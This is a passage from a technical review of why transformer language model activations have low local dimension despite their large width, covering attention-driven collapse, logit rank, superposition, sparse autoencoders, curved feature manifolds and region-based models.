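| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Eigenvalue entropy | Dip, largely due to one token |
| Vallisa and colleagues | Words of one document | Neighbour-based estimator | Peaks, varying by word type |

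The entropy dip is an extreme case of unevenly spread variance. It can't explain the low dimension of a cloud of last-token activations, because that cloud doesn't include the start marker.

### Compression by averaging

Attention has a more general way to make tokens alike. Each attention head gives a token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to, and averages differ less than the things averaged. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out what happens if a network does nothing else. Write the activations of a prompt as one vector shared by every token plus a matrix $R_\ell$ of differences at layer $\ell$. For a network with one head per layer,

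$$\|R_{\ell+1}\| \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\|R_\ell\|^3$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

The cube arises because the differences between tokens affect the output in two ways. The attention weights depend on products of two activations, so if the tokens differ only slightly, every token uses nearly the same weights. The remaining variation in the weights, of order $R^2$, then multiplies the differences between the tokens being averaged, which are of order $R$. If the constant in front is 1, differences of size 0.1 shrink to at most 0.001 after one layer and at most a billionth after two. The activations soon become nearly identical, so their matrix is close to rank one.

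Residual connections can prevent this collapse. Because each layer adds its output to the existing activation, the original differences can pass through the network unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the differences never shrink at any depth. In their experiments, the differences collapsed quickly with attention alone, and residual connections played a critical role in preventing this. Feed-forward parts can slow the collapse by stretching differences, but layer normalisation doesn't prevent it.

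Even if all the tokens in each prompt collapsed to a single vector, those vectors could vary in thousands of directions between prompts. The size of the attention heads doesn't force a low dimension either. In a model of width 4,096, a head typically writes to at most 128 directions, which is several times the usual estimate of the local dimension, and the heads together can cover the full width.

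### What the last layers keep

Near the output, a last-token activation only has to supply the scores for the next token, so the activations for prompts with different meanings but similar continuations no longer need to stay apart. Shai and colleagues saw this in a small transformer, where the last layer lost distinctions that earlier layers had kept.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, looked for the same change in larger models. They trained a simple map from each layer's activations to next-token predictions and measured its error. They also tested how well each layer predicted the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. In OPT-1.3B, the brain predictions were best at layer 17, close to the dimension peak, and next-token error began to fall sharply at the same layer. They conclude that the model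 first builds a description of the text and then narrows it to what is needed to predict the next token. The change was more gradual in Pythia, so the switch may not be sharp in all models.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large matrices of the scores themselves, called logits, with prompts along one side and possible responses along the other. For a single next token, the rank can't exceed the model's width, because the last step multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. That limit doesn't apply to longer responses, because the model runs all its nonlinear layers again after each token, but the matrices still had low approximate rank. They could even generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

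If such a matrix had rank exactly $r$, $r$ numbers per prompt would determine all its logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that a model with this property is essentially equivalent to a much simpler one, called an input-switched affine network, in which each token selects a linear map and a shift that update a hidden vector.

This supports the idea that predictions need far fewer numbers than one might expect. However, rank counts straight-line directions over the whole set of prompts, so it can be much larger than the local dimension. A low rank also limits only the variation that affects the logits, so the activations could still vary in many other directions.

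### Which activations lead to a good prediction

Perhaps only a low-dimensional set of activations can produce a good prediction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined this set in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*. They slightly changed the activations of a whole prefix at one layer, then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the prediction at the last position changed. The low-loss set contains every version of these activations that keeps the prediction error below some threshold.

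Near a successful prediction, the shape of this set depends mainly on the matrix

$$K = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

Here $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, $J$ describes how a small change in the activations alters the logits, and $F$ describes how much a change in the logits alters the probabilities. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the low-loss set extends a distance roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a direction with 100 times the eigenvalue allows about a tenth of the movement. Moving along a direction that $J$ sends to zero has no first-order effect on the prediction.

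The low-loss set is thin in a few directions and thick in nearly all the others, so it is locally high-dimensional. For example, a prefix of 100 tokens in a model of width 4,096 has 409,600 coordinates. The prediction depends on them only through one final activation with 4,096 coordinates, so the Jacobian $J$ has rank at most 4,096. At least 405,504 independent directions therefore have no first-order effect on the prediction.

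In tests on models with about one to nine billion parameters, changes along the sensitive directions harmed predictions orders of magnitude more than equally large changes in other directions. The effective number of sensitive directions, measured as the participation ratio of $K$'s eigenvalues, stayed far below the width. But it grew gradually with depth, while the local dimension of last-token clouds usually falls in later layers. The two can differ because sensitive directions are those in which a change would affect the prediction, whether or not real texts differ along them, while local dimension depends on how activations vary between real texts.

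Later layers would still produce good predictions after small changes to the activations in almost every direction, so the need to predict well does not by itself confine activations to a few dimensions. If real activations vary in only a few dimensions, the cause must lie in what the earlier layers produce.

### How adding updates changes the estimate

The rise at the start is fairly clearly caused by attention, which separates passages that end with the same token by bringing in their contexts. Vallisa and colleagues found that the activations of function words such as "the" and "of" tend to expand and contract earlier than those of words such as nouns. In the two next-token models they tested, the activations of function words also changed neighbours most. They suggest that function words contribute mainly through their relations to other words, so their activations have to accommodate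 many possible contexts before the relation becomes clear.

The residual stream makes it possible to say roughly how much an update changes the estimate. Suppose two neighbouring passages are a distance $r$ apart, and a layer's updates to them differ by $s$ in a perpendicular direction. Their new distance is $\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}$. If $s$ is about the same for every nearby pair, the distances become more alike, and the TwoNN estimate is multiplied by roughly

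$$1 + \frac{s^2}{r^2}$$

An update that differs between passages as much as the passages already differ would double the estimate, for example from 10 to 20.

For $s$ to be about the same for every pair, the updates must vary in many directions. If they depend on only a few variables, some pairs receive nearly identical updates and become close neighbours, while others move apart. When such updates are large, they lower the estimated dimension towards their own. Layers can therefore lower the dimension by adding enough variation along a few directions to outweigh the rest, without erasing anything. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension of the feed-forward updates peaks more sharply than that of the activations, which fits this explanation.

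Updates with a constant $s$ would also move near and far neighbours apart by similar amounts, as Schulte and Rügamer saw in early layers. Lengthening every activation by the same factor leaves the estimate unchanged. It would also hardly affect later layers, because each one normalises its input. However, it increases $r$, so an update of fixed size would have less influence. Measuring $r$ and $s$ at each layer of a real model would show whether this account explains the observed peak.

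Context mixing may not explain the whole rise in dimension. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that broad mixing ends within the first fifth of the layers, after which many heads attend mostly to the start marker and add very little. In most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak in dimension was only beginning at about that depth, so the feed-forward parts or the remaining active heads would have to produce much of the increase.

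### Trained and untrained networks

Comparisons of two models at different stages of training show that learning, not architecture alone, produced both the expansion and the compression of dimension across their layers. Valeriani and colleagues found that the dimension was roughly the same across the layers of the largest iGPT model before training. The first peak appeared early in training, and the minimum in the layers after it developed later. In a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the peak also formed first, while the dimension in the later layers still resembled that of the untrained network. The dimension in the middle layers then fell substantially between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

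Language models also develop their peak in dimension through training. Cheng and Antonello measured Pythia-6.9B at nine checkpoints and found that the peak changed position before settling at layer 13, so the architecture alone does not determine where it is.

In the same model, Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension rose at every layer as training went on. This fits poorly with the idea that training starts with high-dimensional activations and gradually compresses them. But the earliest checkpoint for which they list an estimation scale is step 512, and Li and colleagues found that effective rank collapses at the very start of training. So local dimension could have fallen before step 512 and only partly recovered afterwards.

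Each of these comparisons followed a network of a single size. They show that the profile is learned, but not whether the architecture already keeps the dimension low at every width.

### The overall level

The changes between layers are small compared with the gap between local dimension and width. In the largest ESM-2 model, the local dimension falls about fivefold after the peak, from 32 to between 5 and 7, but the width is 2,560, about 80 times the peak. A full explanation would have to account for why the layers expand the activations to 32 dimensions and not to several hundred.

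For proteins, the data may determine the dimension in the compressed layers. Valeriani and colleagues found nearly the same minimum dimension in models with widths from 480 to 2,560. It was also close to the 6 to 12 dimensions that an earlier study had obtained by comparing protein sequences without a neural network. But the peak dimension rose with model size, so the data alone don't determine the dimension at every layer.

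Text has no comparably direct measure. Instead, Cheng and colleagues suggest removing layers, or restricting the dimension of some layers, while the model processes text. If the model predicted about as well with a much lower peak dimension, the extra dimensions would be a by-product of the processing. If its predictions got much worse, the model would need those dimensions, but we still would not know why so few are enough.

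## Why a wide space is needed when each region has few dimensions

Li and colleagues tested whether a model whose activations vary in only a few directions near any one point can also manage with only a few directions overall. They found the directions along which each model's activations vary most, and either removed those directions or kept only those. They then tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options each.

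| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

With only the top ten directions, all six tested models scored below the 0.25 accuracy expected from guessing. Removing those ten, or even the top 50, changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The directions with the most variance are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for answering these questions.

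The experiment doesn't show how many of the other directions a model needs. Pythia-1B has 2,048 coordinates, so removing 50 directions leaves nearly the whole space, and the remaining directions may duplicate some of the lost information. Quemy's compression experiments, in which models needed 70% to 90% of their width, are better evidence on that point. Both results make sense if the few directions available near one activation differ from those near another.

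### Superposition

One reason the local directions could differ is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have coordinates. Under this hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a model gives each feature of a text (such as being a question or being about dogs) its own direction. An activation is then the sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

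*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose two neighbouring features, 72° apart, are both active with strength 1. Projecting their sum onto the first direction gives $1 + \cos 72°$, or 1.31, instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the second feature. If all five features were active at this strength, they would sum to zero and every projection would be 0, so the scheme works only when few features are active.

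*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the sizes involved:

$$\text{active features} \ll \text{coordinates} \ll \text{features} \ll \text{combinations of active features}$$

Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 features in random directions, with 12 features active in each activation. As long as the same 12 stay active, only their strengths can change, so the activation stays on a flat 12-dimensional piece. There are about $10^{49}$ such pieces, one for each choice of 12 features, and together they span the whole space. If the features are equally common and independent, the effective rank of the activations is about 97% of 4,096.

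This gives both a low local dimension and a wide space, but a nearest-neighbour estimator would give a local dimension far above 12. The earlier example had only 1,225 flat sheets, so a sample of 10,000 points would put about eight on each. Here, two activations have about a 0.2% chance of sharing any active feature, and practically no chance of sharing all 12. An activation's nearest neighbours would therefore be on other pieces, at nearly equal distances, which would raise the estimate.

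Sparse features can therefore explain the published estimates only if similar texts activate mostly the same features, so that neighbouring activations share them. This is plausible, because Osman and colleagues found that activations for the same word cluster together in most layers. In that case, the estimates depend as much on how features occur together as on how many are active.

### Why reading features takes width

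A few dozen coordinates wouldn't be enough, even if only 12 strengths vary near a point, because each layer begins by multiplying the activation by matrices. The layer reads a feature by taking the activation's dot product with some direction, and every other active feature can interfere with the result.

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1, their interference partly cancels, typically leaving a total of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 12 other features active, the total is about 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.5 in 48 dimensions, where an absent feature could easily look present.

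Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, work out how much width this kind of reading requires. Let $m$ be the total number of features and $k$ the largest number active at once. If the model could use any decoding method, a width on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ would be enough. With dot products alone, a width on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and the model needs at least

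$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

up to a constant that depends on the accuracy required. The square arises because the interference from all $k$ active features could push in the same direction. To keep the total error below $\epsilon$, each one must contribute less than $\epsilon/k$, and fitting in $m$ directions with such small dot products takes a width of about $(k/\epsilon)^2 \log m$. Adding a threshold to each readout, as a neuron does, doesn't help much.

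If we ignore the constants, the two sufficient widths for 12 active features out of 65,536 are about 100 and 1,600. These widths show why a model that reads its features with dot products may need many times more coordinates than it has active features, but they aren't predictions for real models. The larger width is enough for even the worst combinations of features, which may never occur in text.

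### How many features are active

The number of dictionary directions that a sparse autoencoder uses for each activation is an estimate of $k$ in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, which used between about 38 and 118 directions per token, depending on the autoencoder.

Part of that range exists because developers set the number of active features, either directly or through a penalty during training. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) looked for the correct number. They first used artificial data made from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active features recovered the true ones. When limited to five, the autoencoder blended features that tended to occur together.

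The blended features reconstructed the data better than the true ones under the same limit, with an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the number of active features is right. Blending also makes the dictionary's directions more alike, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the number of active features that made the directions least alike.

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the directions became much more alike when fewer than about 200 features were active. Individual features also best identified known properties of the text when about 200 were active. In one Gemma layer, a wide range of counts gave similar results, and the researchers say their method is better at ruling out counts that are too low than at finding an exact optimum.

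Most estimates of local dimension are between 5 and 40, so the number of active features is often several times the local dimension. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reported much higher estimates after applying the MLE with ten neighbours to GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In the first layer, the local dimension was 60 to 107 for features that respond to a single token and 118 to 180 for features that respond to several unrelated things. In Gemma's middle layers, the two figures were about 36 and 499. These results are grouped by feature, so they're hard to compare with estimates from an ordinary sample of text, but they are a reason not to treat a dozen as a universal value.

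### What could explain the difference

Many more features can be active than there are local dimensions. If the same 100 features are active throughout a neighbourhood, its activations lie on a flat 100-dimensional piece, but they may fill only a 12-dimensional part of it. But *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an accurate autoencoder uses no more features than the local dimension, it has to switch to different features even between nearby activations.

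Features may also vary together. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a different range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three are active at a time, but all ten represent one variable, the count. If most features belonged to families like this, the number of active features would be two or three times the number of variables.

Features can also vary together because they persist through a text. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 unrelated directions would account for about 12%. So much of an activation seems to carry over from earlier in the text, which would lower the dimension of a cloud of activations taken from a single text.

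The same researchers also collected activations from many texts at a single token position, and found that the estimated dimension of the resulting cloud rose steadily with position. They interpret this as concepts accumulating as the text goes on. If so, the fixed number of active features per token used in many autoencoders is only an average over short and long contexts.

Some active features may vary too little for the estimators to detect, like the thin directions of the Gaussian clouds discussed earlier. If 12 of 100 active features varied with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 88 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the 88 would raise the dimension estimated from 10,000 activations by only about a quarter.

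Estimator bias could also explain part of the difference, but judging by Quemy's calibration, the bias is too small to make 100 independently varying features look like a dozen.

Features that vary together seem the most likely main cause, because superposition can't explain the low estimates without them. One could test this directly by counting the independent ways in which feature strengths differ among each activation's nearest neighbours. If there were about a dozen, the two kinds of measurement would agree.

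### Curved features

Some features don't correspond to a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including circles for days and months and spirals for numbers in addition problems. It concludes that the evidence contradicts the claim that models represent all features as single directions. The weaker claim that models represent some features this way has much support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

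A curve that represents a single variable can span many dimensions. The character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied follow a curve that needs about six. Spacing 150 counts evenly along a straight line from the origin instead would make the last activation 150 times as long as the first. Layers also normalise the length of their inputs, which would make the counts indistinguishable because all points on such a line have the same direction.

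Bending the curve through more dimensions makes nearby values easier to separate. As a simple example, spread the 150 counts evenly around a circle and detect the count 40 by taking the dot product with its vector. The result is 1 for a count of 40 and still 0.91 for a count of 50. Now use the six-dimensional curve

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 3}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta)$$

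which has points of the same length. The result for a count of 50 falls to 0.63, and neighbouring counts are more than twice as far apart. The disadvantage is that the response no longer simply fades with distance. It drops to -0.44 for counts 30 away and returns to 0 for counts 50 away.

Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reproduced it by compressing 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions. The rebound is the counterpart in curved representations of interference in superposition, since in both cases the model fits more distinctions into a space than it could keep perfectly separate.

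The extra dimensions also make computation easier. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model must compare the current character count with the line's width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for one number to line up with the curve for the other at a small offset, so their dot product is largest when a few characters remain. If each number lay along a single direction, the dot product would just multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

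### How similarity determines the shape

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a more general account of why features form curves. It treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year, and makes two assumptions. The first is that each value $z$ has its own direction $\phi(z)$, a vector of length 1 that changes continuously with $z$. The second is that when two values are a short distance $\delta$ apart, the cosine similarity between their directions is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of $\delta^2$.

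The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice the difference between 1 and their cosine, so for nearby values

$$|\phi(z) - \phi(z')|^2 = 2\big(1 - g(\delta^2)\big) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2$$

Every short step in the concept therefore becomes a step $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long in the activation space. A path's length is the sum of its short steps, so it scales by the same factor. For example, dates would form a closed loop on which a week always covers the same length, however much the loop bends.

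The similarities between every pair of values determine the whole shape, apart from its orientation, and how many dimensions it needs. Suppose 150 values lie around a loop, and the similarity between two values falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as they get farther apart. If it reaches 0 at 50 steps, five directions hold 90% of the vectors' total squared length, but if it reaches 0 at 10 steps, holding that share takes 25 directions. Both cases have only one variable, but finer distinctions between its values require a wider space.

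Limited evidence supports the two assumptions. Modell and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small represents years of the twentieth century, and how a text-embedding model from OpenAI represents colours and dates. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them, because recent years were farther apart.

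The match improved to a correlation of 0.99 when the researchers measured time on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They chose that scale after the simpler one failed, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction. Dates fitted a circle well and colours less well, but only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few leading directions. The remaining directions often had clear structure too, so the simple concepts probably leave out some of what the model represents.

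Modell and colleagues also argue that curves let later layers read more properties of a concept. Reading only the value $z$ requires little more than a gentle arc. Reading any polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$ requires $p+2$ dimensions in their construction, because a dot product can only combine functions that already have their own directions. For example, a dot product can't pick out the 1970s on a straight timeline, because its result always rises or falls steadily with the year.

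Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such readable functions in Llama 2-7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. Five functions of time were enough to roughly separate the decades. With 32 functions of location, many US states had a function that singled them out. The model therefore represents time, a single variable, along at least several directions, and location, which has two variables, along many more.

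The model also uses the time curve. When Modell added vectors along this curve to the model's activations, the release years in its answers moved towards the chosen years. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the location surface, so the states may be separate for a different reason, such as the words that occur near place names.

Curvature and superposition can occur together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds each artificial data point by adding points from a few low-dimensional shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. If an activation combined 12 curves that each bend through six dimensions, the curves could span 72 dimensions while the activation varied locally in only 12, or 24 if each feature's strength also varied. Thousands of concepts active in other texts could fill the remaining space.

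Autoencoders break curves like these into many pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that if a feature fills part of a six-dimensional subspace and only two dictionary directions can be active for it, halving the error takes at least about four times as many directions. In Mistral-7B, where the months form a ring, 12 autoencoder features contributed most to representing them. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts a model has.

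### Dividing the space into regions

Another approach models the regions directly, without assuming a shared list of features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Their model, called a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation $x$ in region $j$ as

$$x = \mu_j + W_j z + \varepsilon$$

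where $\mu_j$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_j$ are its local directions, $z$ holds the activation's position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each region has ten local directions, which can differ from those of every other region. The centres and directions were learned together from 100 million activations per model.

Shafran and colleagues used ten local directions everywhere as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping the training manageable. Ten is close to many estimates of local dimension, but they chose it rather than measured it. The noise term covers every coordinate, so it can absorb variation that the ten directions miss. Fitting the model with 5, 20 and 50 local directions and comparing how well each version predicts new activations would give better evidence about the true number.

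Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. In tests that changed one piece of information inside the model, such as the continent a city is in, the regions usually worked better than autoencoder features. For continents in Gemma, the regions scored 85.7 and the autoencoder features scored 71.7. On a multiple-choice task in Llama, the regions scored 70.5 and the autoencoder features 65.6, but ordinary principal directions scored higher than both, at 74.3.

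People or an automated judge could also make sense of 96% of the regional description, weighted by size of contribution, compared with 29% for autoencoders. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the judges checked whether an activation's neighbours within a region shared a theme, but compared each autoencoder feature with a written description made in advance.

Using only the centres of the regions in Gemma left the score for continents at 86, but lowered the score on the multiple-choice task, which depends on the position of the correct answer, from 80 to 39. An activation's region therefore carries some of the information, and its position within the region carries the rest. A model needs enough room to keep thousands of regions apart, even if each has only a few local directions.

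### Why so few features vary at once

Superposition and curvature both explain how a wide space can contain regions with few dimensions, but neither explains why only a few features vary within each region. Autoencoders can't explain this either, because their training forces them to represent each activation with few features.

Interference between features might limit how many can be active at once. If a model needs a width of about $k^2 \log m$ to read $k$ active features out of $m$, the largest possible $k$ grows roughly as the square root of the width. Going from 768 to 2,048 coordinates would then allow about 63% more active features. But Mabrok's estimates of local dimension rose by at most 17% over width increases of up to that size. Wider models seem to use the extra width for something else, perhaps to store more features or to read them more accurately.

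The limit could instead come from the text, if passages that produce similar activations differ in only a few ways that the model represents. To help separate these explanations, researchers could train models of several widths on artificial text, controlling how many properties vary independently between similar passages and raising that number well beyond a dozen. If the local dimension kept rising with the number of properties at every width, the low dimension seen with ordinary text would probably come from the text. If the local dimension stopped rising at a level that depended on the width, interference would be the more likely cause.
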